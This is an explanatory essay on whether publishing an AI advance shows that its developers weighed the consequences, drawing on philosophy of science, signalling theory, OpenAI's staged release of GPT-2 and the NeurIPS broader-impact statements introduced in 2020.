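# Does publishing an AI advance show that its developers weighed the consequences?

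## What it means to weigh consequences, and what could show it

A capability advance in artificial intelligence (AI) is a method, model or result that lets AI systems do something new, or do an existing task better or more cheaply. Universities and companies announce advances in conference papers, technical reports and blog posts, and sometimes put the model itself online. Other people then build products on the work, copy it, misuse it or extend it. The downstream consequences of an advance are the effects of these activities on people and society.

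Legislators, journalists and other researchers often want to know whether the developers thought about those consequences before publishing. Usually they have only the publication to go on, and it is a poor record of what its authors thought. The biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* that the scientific paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he did not accuse it of getting the facts wrong. Papers record even less of the moral reasoning than of the scientific reasoning, because authors have to justify their method to reviewers but need not mention society at all unless the venue requires an impact statement (a passage on the work's possible social effects). The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) adds in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* that scientists make some socially important choices when they tune a method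 or interpret data, and that a reader of the final report may not see that there was a choice.

A team may argue for weeks about whether to publish and never mention it in the paper, while another may write a full page on possible harms in the last hour before a deadline.

### Noticing, weighing and changing something

Saying that developers considered the consequences can mean that they noticed them, weighed them, or acted on them. Suppose a team invents a method for copying anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording, and hopes it will help people who have lost their speech. If one member remarks that fraudsters could use it to impersonate relatives on the phone, the team has noticed a consequence. To weigh it, the team must also ask how likely and how bad the fraud would be, compare that with the good to patients, and treat holding the work back as a real option. The fullest form of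 consideration is changing something as a result, such as keeping the trained model private, building a detector for copied voices, or dropping the project.

People often notice a possible consequence without acting on it, and careful weighing can also properly end in no change. Douglas gives an example from the first test of a plutonium bomb. Physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end human life. Hans Bethe calculated that this was impossible, and the test went ahead. The explosion would have looked the same to a distant observer if nobody had considered the atmosphere, so the evidence of weighing is Bethe's calculation. Douglas's other example is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Scientists' concerns about the technique led to a conference at Asilomar in California, and they looked for ways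 to make the risks acceptable before going on, which changed their work in a way outsiders could see.

The changes a team makes after weighing consequences are easier to detect than the weighing itself, so anyone who looks only for changes will miss the careful teams that found nothing to change. They may also wrongly conclude that a company weighed the consequences, because a company may hold a model back to keep it from competitors and describe the decision as caution.

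Scholars of "responsible innovation", a field that studies how society might steer new technology, use a similar scheme. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists its usual dimensions: anticipating possible effects, reflecting on purposes and motives, deliberating with people outside the project, and responding by adjusting the direction or pace of the work. Anticipating is close to noticing, and responding is close to changing something. None of the three grades covers deliberation with outsiders, which Genus and Stirling consider essential. They argue that reflection has to be more than private self-questioning, because the capacity for it is spread over many people and institutions.

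This matters in AI because a report on a large model may list hundreds of names. One engineer on such a team can worry about the fraud problem while the procedure for approving the release does not cover it. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, describe a similar case in social media. Early internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple design changes could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. By their account, the company closed the teams that did the research and never adopted the changes at scale, because they also lowered advertising revenue. Individual employees had noticed the harm and tested remedies. If revenue was the reason, the company also weighed a consequence of the changes, though not in the way the researchers had hoped.

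The grades therefore apply differently to an organisation. It has noticed a consequence when the concern reaches somebody with authority over the release. It has weighed the consequence when that person, or a committee, compares harm with benefit before deciding, and it has changed something when the comparison changes the decision. The opposite failure is also possible, where every project has a review form but nobody thinks about the consequences while filling it in.

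Philosophers disagree about who should bear the duty. Douglas (2014), in *The moral terrain of science*, maps the ethics of science along four dimensions, one of which is whether a responsibility falls on the individual or the community. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their duty to produce knowledge against their duty to society, but that the two can be reconciled at the collective level. If Politi is right, an author who never discussed social effects has not necessarily neglected a duty, provided that someone else in the system was responsible for considering those effects and did so. An outsider would then have to examine the system as well as the author.

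### Which harms a developer answers for

Developers commonly describe the harms of their work as "unintended consequences". In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton used a narrower term, "unanticipated consequences", for outcomes that the person acting did not foresee, whether welcome or unwelcome. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the two terms differ. Its interviews found that computer scientists rarely tried to anticipate consequences. Every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, because nobody can intend an outcome without anticipating it, but an unintended consequence can be anticipated. The voice-copying team, for example, does not intend fraud but may foresee it.

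Do and colleagues cite a warning by the scholars Parvin and Pollock that loose use of "unintended" lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". They still deliberately use the term broadly, to include effects that researchers did not address but could have foreseen. A developer who calls a harm unintended is saying only that they did not aim to cause it, which leaves open whether they knew about it or should have known.

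Douglas's argument starts from ordinary life, where people are held responsible for some effects they did not intend. She distinguishes recklessness from negligence, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg and general legal usage. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without knowing it but should have known. In her example, a landowner burns brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours. The landowner was negligent if they never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if they saw the danger, decided not to care and lit it anyway. The neighbours' loss is the same in both cases, and only the landowner's state of mind differs.

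Douglas argues that scientists are not exempt from weighing the consequences of their work. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that research requires complete freedom, which would leave somebody else to worry about the effects. Douglas compares this claim with the position of a defence lawyer, who need not report a client's past crimes. The lawyer's exemption works because the court system gives other people the job of uncovering crime, but science has no similar arrangement for considering consequences. Creating one would mean putting overseers with real authority at every decision point in a project, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas also denies that knowledge outranks every other good, since nobody would hand over children for chemical testing, however much science might learn from it.

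The legal test for negligence is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists work in close communities that constantly discuss the implications and risks of their research. The state of discussion in a field is on record, so an outsider can often establish what a team should have foreseen, even without access to the private deliberations that would show what it did foresee.

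Under her standard, a team that names a serious and unreasonable risk in its paper and publishes with no precaution is reckless rather than negligent. This is awkward for anyone who reads a list of possible harms as a sign of virtue, because the list can make the team more culpable. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the team not to write any risks down.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of basic research. Its best-known form is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). Other technologies and habits have by then come to depend on the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

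The dilemma is a good reason not to judge developers by hindsight, since neither harm nor its absence after publication proves whether they were careful. It is a much weaker excuse for not thinking about consequences at all. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge himself thought decisions about similar technologies can supply the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even when the details of the new one are still unknown. He also recommended making choices that people can correct later and keeping several technical options open. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, dispute one of the dilemma's premises. They argue that practical purposes now dominate even what used to be basic research, so people can debate those purposes at the start, when funders and researchers set the agenda.

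Much AI work fits their description. The voice-copying team will probably open its paper by predicting benefits to patients, and a team that can predict those benefits can also ask who will suffer. The objection is stronger for work such as an optimisation theorem with a hundred possible uses.

### A test for evidence

If the paper alone cannot settle whether its authors weighed anything, the next step is to ask how far any given sign should shift an outsider's opinion. Probability theory has a standard tool for this, the likelihood ratio. Take two rival hypotheses, that a team weighed the consequences and that it did not. Estimate how probable the sign would be under each, and divide the one by the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the rule: the evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable,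 and the ratio measures how strongly. To update an opinion, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. If 300 of 1,000 teams with a finished capability advance weighed the consequences, an outsider who knows nothing else about one of these teams should put the chance that it did so at 30%.

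Suppose that 90% of the teams that weighed consequences publish, since a few decide against it, and that 95% of the other teams do. Then 270 teams that weighed consequences publish, along with 665 that didn't, so about 29% of the 935 publishing teams weighed them. Learning that a team has published therefore lowers the estimate from 30% to about 29%.

Suppose instead the outsider learns that the team delayed its paper so that outside reviewers could assess the likely effects. Say 20% of the teams that weighed consequences would do this, and 2% of the teams that didn't, since they might have another motive for a delay. That gives 60 careful teams and 14 careless ones, so the estimate rises to 60 out of 74, or about 81%.

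| Sign (invented figures) | Among teams that weighed | Among teams that did not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Delays for outside review | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |
| Does not delay | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 26% |
| Delays, once delay has become fashionable | 20% | 10% | 2 | 46% |

As the third row shows, a delay is strong evidence of care, but the absence of a delay is only weak evidence of carelessness, because most careful teams in this example do not delay either. A rare sign can still be strong evidence. If only 2% of careful teams and 0.2% of careless ones did something, the ratio would again be 10, and the *Encyclopedia* entry states that the absolute size of the probabilities does not matter.

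Some statisticians and philosophers, known as likelihoodists, accept such ratios only where the probabilities are objective, as with a coin of known bias. Nobody has counted careful and careless AI teams, so a strict likelihoodist would decline to put a number on any of this. The 30% starting point is also a matter of opinion, on which a critic of the industry and an employee of it will differ. The exercise is still useful as a way to examine each piece of evidence, by asking how often a team that had never thought about the consequences would have done the same thing. Simply counting the signs would be misleading, because their ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent, and five reassuring documents from one communications department are little more evidence than one.

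### Why cost matters, and what cheap text has done

The delay in the example is good evidence because careless teams seldom bother with one. In a fast field, a team that delays may lose the credit for being first. International relations scholars call acts of this kind costly signals. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined these as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. The brief sorts them by when the sender bears the cost. A public commitment to test a model ties the sender's hands, since breaking it brings embarrassment later. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, paid at the outset, while sustained verification is paid for in instalments. Some investments, such as work on more interpretable models, cost money up front that the developer may later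 recover.

A sign is informative to the extent that a thoughtful team can produce it more easily than a thoughtless one, so expense alone is not enough. A testing laboratory that every large company would build anyway, to make its products work, is weak evidence of concern for society. For the same reason, some inexpensive signs are good ones. Bethe's calculation took only a physicist's time and some paper, but nobody could have produced it without confronting the question. A specific forecast of misuse, with an estimate of its size and a test of the proposed remedy, is also hard to produce without thinking about the consequences.

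*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers. Any visible act of a company can inform outsiders about its intentions, whether or not the company meant it to. Explicit promises to behave ethically "do not and cannot on their own" do this; they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock calls this weakness fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without performing the act behind it. Two further points limit what costly signals can show. A signal may cost so much that a company sending it cannot compete, so its absence may reflect market pressure more than a lack of ethical concern. And once developers learn that outsiders reward a certain signal, they have a reason to send it just to get the reward. The last row of the table shows this effect, with the estimate reaching only 46% when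 careless teams delay at half the rate of careful ones.

Written statements have become much easier to fake since language models arrived. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured the effect on hiring at Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Before the launch, workers who sent well-tailored letters were more likely to hear back from employers. Afterwards the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site, with the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rising by 22%.

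In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. The simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The same mechanism applies to research papers as to cover letters, though a specialist reviewer may see through an empty paragraph more easily than an employer with fifty bids to read. A page on social effects used to take someone at least an afternoon, and a language model can now draft one in seconds. This hurts sincere authors too, because readers cannot tell their page from the others. Readers who want to know whether developers weighed the consequences have reason to do what the employers did and look at conduct that takes longer to build up.

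### What exactly the developers publish

The conduct to look for depends on what developers publish, which can be at least four different things, alone or together. A method is a procedure, such as a new way of training a model, that others with enough skill and computing power can repeat. A result is a finding, such as a proof or a demonstration that a safeguard fails. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and releasing them openly lets anyone run and alter the model. A performance claim, such as a test score, describes what a system can do without giving readers the means to do it.

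Forms of publication differ in how far the developers can correct a mistake, which was Collingridge's concern. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after release, but nobody can recall a published method or weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A claim about performance reveals the least, though it may still spur competitors, who learn from it that the result is possible.

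A precaution is stronger evidence of concern for society when a careless developer would be less likely to take it. Keeping weights private is weak evidence, since a company that sells access to its model would do so anyway, but giving up sales is stronger evidence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model's skill at cyberattack made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. The restriction meant giving up customers, at least for a time, which a careless developer would have had little reason to accept. Reporting that a model is too capable to sell is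 also a form of advertising, and publishing those claims required much less sacrifice than restricting the model.

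## GPT-2: a language model released in stages, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld most of it out of concern that people might misuse it. It released the rest in stages over the next nine months. Outsiders can learn more about this case than about most because Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff who took part in the decision.

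### What OpenAI released, and when

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and by predicting one word after another it could continue almost any passage a user typed in. Shevlane quotes a sample in which GPT-2 expanded a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news report. The report included a biologist from the University of La Paz, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI said in the post announcing the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that the output was reasonable about half the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. Its mistakes included descriptions of fires burning under water.

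OpenAI at first published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, along with a technical paper. It withheld the other three, the training data and the training code because, it said, people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

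*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the full sequence of releases. It is a first-party report, since most of its authors worked at OpenAI and several of the others belonged to OpenAI's partner institutions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
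| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First edition of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, and a stronger detector |

In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues describe staged release as the process OpenAI chose at the outset, which makes the plan seem more settled than it was. In its February post, OpenAI gave no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appeared in May, and MIT Technology Review reported it at the time as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

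### What the delay was used to find out

During the delay, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text. The standard contract required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds.

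*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, points out that testers may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board should choose them. At least one of the partners testing GPT-2 did publish an uncomfortable result. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and found that the model quickly learned to produce propaganda consistent with each ideology.

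The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the 774-million version, which was already public, was nearly as convincing.

The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or more. To see why it might need to be so accurate, suppose that GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a website's million posts, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It would catch 950 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag about 50,000 posts written by people.

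OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the announcement. So the warning may have drawn some would-be abusers to the subject. The researchers also acknowledged that their monitoring could miss sophisticated criminals and states, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

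### Inside OpenAI

A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described how the decision came about. In 2018 people across the company were playing with early versions of GPT-2 and wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and shared samples with colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

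OpenAI had other motives besides concern about misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted to make a symbolic break with the habit of publishing everything while the stakes were still fairly low, so that the field would have practice when more dangerous models arrived. Competition mattered too. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related system and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon be talking about machine-written text, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

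The case reaches the highest of the three grades because OpenAI noticed a danger, weighed it and changed what it released. The February decision was a cautious guess, and, unusually, most of the weighing came after it, in time for the later stages. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague "freaked out" Cameron by pointing out that the company had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. Khurana, a policy analyst, argued in 2019 that short-term restrictions were useful because they force researchers to confront the implications of their work.

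The effect of OpenAI's later weighing of the consequences is harder to judge. In August the company said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might alter its plan to release the full model. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI went ahead with every stage. We would expect the same outcome whether the evidence was reassuring or the company had already made up its mind.

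### The charge of publicity

Howard (2019), writing in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* the day after the announcement, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy were mostly favourable, even if they did not think this particular model especially risky.

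The charge of hype had some basis. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could, and the digital rights group EFF complained of headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". In a message quoted by The Next Web, the researcher Matt Gardner wrote that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The company was also raising capital that year, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

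Shevlane offers a reason why such warnings provoke suspicion even when sincere. To justify holding a model back, a laboratory has to say that the model can do something new and powerful. Scientists get credit for new and powerful results, so a warning about risk is also a claim to a breakthrough. University researchers were already annoyed that company laboratories got more than their share of attention, and many read the warning about GPT-2 as another bid for attention.

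A laboratory afraid of misuse and one seeking attention could have written much the same post in February, so the announcement does little to show which explanation is right. The work done over the following months is better evidence. A publicity stunt does not require contracts with four universities, months of reading extremist forums, or a report that the feared misuse has not appeared, which makes the original alarm look exaggerated. Some of this work also helped OpenAI's reputation, so the laboratory may have had mixed motives.

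OpenAI's defence was that attention was part of the purpose. Jack Clark, its policy director, replied to critics that the idea was to have a conversation about how to assess such risks, and a company cannot start a public debate without attracting attention. By November other developers had released larger models, which removed much of the reason for holding GPT-2 back, but OpenAI kept to this defence, saying it had followed its original plan to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

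### How much did the delay protect?

Critics also objected that withholding the model was futile because others could rebuild it. They were largely right that others could. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model after some 200 hours of work, using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, but his version was much weaker than the original. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one. The software company Salesforce followed in September with a slightly larger model, CTRL.

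Google's cloud division supplied computing power for these projects. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that would show off its chips, and that the person who arranged the help asked the students to release the model quietly.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Later attempts have sometimes delayed access for less time. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

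OpenAI might have gained more time if it had shared the larger versions with more researchers. The Brown students built their copy partly because they could not get access to the original. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also asked for access. OpenAI offered them a demonstration that they could query but whose inner workings they could not examine. This was useless for their planned research, so they trained their own model.

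This bears on another complaint, that OpenAI had broken a scientific norm. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, said in an article carried by The Lowdown Blog (2019) that withholding such work put academics "at a big disadvantage". Few universities could afford to train large models, and without the weights they could not check OpenAI's claims or study the dangers it described. The objection is serious because more people can look for a model's faults outside a laboratory than inside it.

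Several other developers held models back, but often for reasons that had little to do with misuse. An employee of the company Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to OpenAI to publish a rival version first. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia published the code for an even larger model without the weights, and Cameron believed it did so to avoid bad press. An outsider would have been wrong to take every one of these delays as a sign of careful thought.

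Leahy, by contrast, had meant to publish his copy and decided against it. Clark told him about Russian disinformation campaigns, which made him hesitate but did not change his mind. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, argued that this model would probably do little harm but that the habit of caution was worth protecting. The researcher persuaded him at once. Leahy was a student who had hoped to impress people with the release, so withholding it was a real sacrifice, and he made it to support a norm rather than to prevent a particular harm.

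### When publishing is the careful choice

The team that built Grover, another language model, did not see holding back as the mark of a thoughtful developer. They built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to recognise it. They published the code, gave the largest version to researchers who asked for it by email, and released a detector that spotted Grover's articles about 92% of the time. Their lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because nobody would then be ready when an adversary built a better one.

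Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when an argument like this is sound. Publishing a dangerous result helps attackers only if they could not have discovered it themselves and have the skill to use it. It therefore most helps people of middling ability, who can apply an idea but could not have come up with it. Publishing helps defenders if they did not already know of the problem and there is an effective remedy that people can easily adopt. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the argument that someone else would publish anyway, and asked what policy the whole field should follow.

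Zellers and others had borrowed their case for openness from computer security, where it often works. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, the manufacturer can usually write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects little. Publishing it after a short warning to the manufacturer leaves most people safer.

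Flaws can be harder to fix in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles the locks more than the software. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful in ordinary life and which no update can remove. A detector might help, but using it would mean monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. When Grover's creators filtered its output through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in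 a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Even so, a careful team using their framework could decide to publish for several reasons. The team may find that a cheap defence exists, or that the likely attackers already have the knowledge. It may also accept some extra misuse in exchange for benefits that the framework deliberately leaves out, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A reader therefore has to look at the reasoning behind an immediate release to judge it.

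Grover's creators made their reasoning fairly easy to check, since they named the threat and the remedy and measured how well the remedy worked. Salesforce's reasoning is much harder to check. Before releasing CTRL, the company consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, and it posted the Partnership's list of questions for researchers alongside the model. The questions are good ones, such as why the researchers might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce's staff wrote answers, but when Shevlane asked to see them, the company said they were confidential. The Partnership's staff had not recommended releasing the model and did not think it was their place to. Outsiders can learn only that Salesforce had a procedure and then published.

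### The predicted harms, and the GPT-3 paper

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper's "Broader Impacts" section also updated the record of GPT-2's misuse. OpenAI's researchers had kept watching the forums, and after the burst of discussion in spring 2019 they found less experimentation and no successful use. Professional threat analysts told them that state-sponsored groups had not discernibly changed their operations.

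Fifteen months after the first announcement, OpenAI had found no successful campaign of machine-written fake news, spam or impersonation. This gave some support to the critics who had called GPT-2 harmless. But OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and it was least able to observe the best-equipped abusers. It had also warned about large language models in general, and it repeated the warning in the GPT-3 paper, predicting that misuse would become more attractive once models were reliable enough to work without a person checking every output. The lack of known successful misuse in GPT-2's first year could not test that prediction, especially for the much stronger models whose weights other developers later released.

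Bias was easier to confirm because researchers could measure it in the model without waiting for anyone to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues found that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men. The GPT-3 researchers tested 388 occupations and found that, for 83% of them, the model was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than a word for a woman. Neither result shows how often biased text harmed anyone.

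OpenAI's February 2019 list of harms also had gaps. The GPT-3 paper added fraudulent student essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. Shevlane points out that the list also omitted governments' potential use of language models to sift through people's messages. He attributes this omission to the logic of staged release, in which a laboratory that delays a model has to name a danger that earlier models did not already pose. GPT-2 was much better than its predecessors at writing text but not at classifying it.

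The GPT-3 section is far more detailed than the few paragraphs on harm in the 2019 announcement. It sorts possible abusers by skill and resources, reports tests for gender, racial and religious bias, and compares the computing power used to train the two models. This is good evidence that the team noticed consequences and studied some of them, but weaker evidence that anything changed, because the section does not connect its findings to a decision about who should have the model.

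OpenAI eventually made GPT-2 available for download, but it never did the same with GPT-3. It sold access through an online interface, which let it vet developers, monitor what they did and cut off those who broke its rules. One employee told Shevlane that this was "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". The interface was also OpenAI's first commercial product, which gave the company a financial reason not to release the weights.

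## Impact statements at machine-learning conferences since 2020

The "Broader Impacts" section of the GPT-3 paper was not entirely voluntary. The paper appeared at the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which began that year to require a statement on social effects from every author. NeurIPS dropped the requirement a year later. This makes a rough natural experiment, since outsiders can compare what much the same community wrote before, during and after the requirement.

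### Before anybody asked

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the authors treated as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

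Two papers mentioned that their work might do harm, and only one discussed it. The papers that did not mention harm included some on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images, though other researchers had already studied the dangers of these techniques. Most of the papers (68%) did not mention a social need either.

Highly cited papers are not typical, and the count would have missed a remark about harm in the middle of a paper. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covered far more papers in less depth, using word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Two of the values concerned society, one covering fairness, privacy and ethics and the other social implications. Neither stood out in AI fields such as computer vision, where authors stressed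 performance, generalizability and novelty. Word lists are crude, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic labelling missed values that authors expressed indirectly. Abstracts also have little room for caveats. Still, both studies found that AI researchers put technical values such as performance ahead of social ones.

When almost no papers mentioned harm, even those from careful teams, an outsider could learn very little from the omission. If the outsider again started from an invented 30% chance that a team was careful, a paper that didn't mention harm would lower that estimate only to 29%, even if every paper that did mention harm came from a careful team.

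### The 2020 rule

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review require authors to discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their research. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) says the proposal aimed to make the effects of research more transparent and to encourage work on reducing the harms. NeurIPS adopted much the same idea, requiring in its call for papers a statement on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", covering both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors who saw no social consequences, for instance because their work was very theoretical, could write that there were none to foresee, using a sentence the conference supplied.

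The organisers asked reviewers to check whether authors had "adequately addressed" the subject. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds but could not reject it solely because of its statement. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the conference sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

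It was unclear whether a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone. The call for papers allowed it, but according to a later account of the conference, it became possible only in 2021. Either way, with only 13 referrals among more than 9,000 submissions, an author had little to fear from a poor statement.

### What authors wrote when they had to

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt, read the 361 shorter statements, and judged that 185, or 10% of the total, were in effect refusals to answer. The average statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences. The example that NeurIPS gave its authors had 191 words, so many people may have written roughly what they thought the organisers expected. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest,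 at 4,337 words, was in the GPT-3 paper, which also named the individuals who had worked on threats, fairness and ethics. Assigning people to such work takes more effort than having the lead author fill in a section before the deadline.

The subject of the paper mattered much more than the author's employer. Authors declined to answer in about a quarter of papers on theory and on optimization, compared with 2% of those on applications. The rate was 11% for papers written only by academics, 7% for those written only by company researchers and 9% for mixed teams. Only eight refusals came from company papers, so these differences may be due to chance. A third of all papers had both academic and company authors, which also makes the comparison less clear.

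Ashurst and colleagues gauged how willing authors were to name harms by counting the statements that used certain words. Words like "positive" appeared in 90% of the statements and words like "negative" in 80%. The gap was wider for strengths (60%) and limitations (37%). The researchers call the measure crude because it misses effects that an author describes without using the listed words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of the statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment, and 6% mentioned effects on work. The statements were supposed to address effects on society, but many authors treated efficiency as a good in itself and never said whom it would help or hurt. Researchers were already praising efficiency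 in their papers before 2020.

Some authors denied any harm. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described the benefits at length and ended with a short warning, for example that people might use any method of this type for military purposes. Several gave no reason and just copied the sentence NeurIPS had offered to authors who foresaw no consequences.

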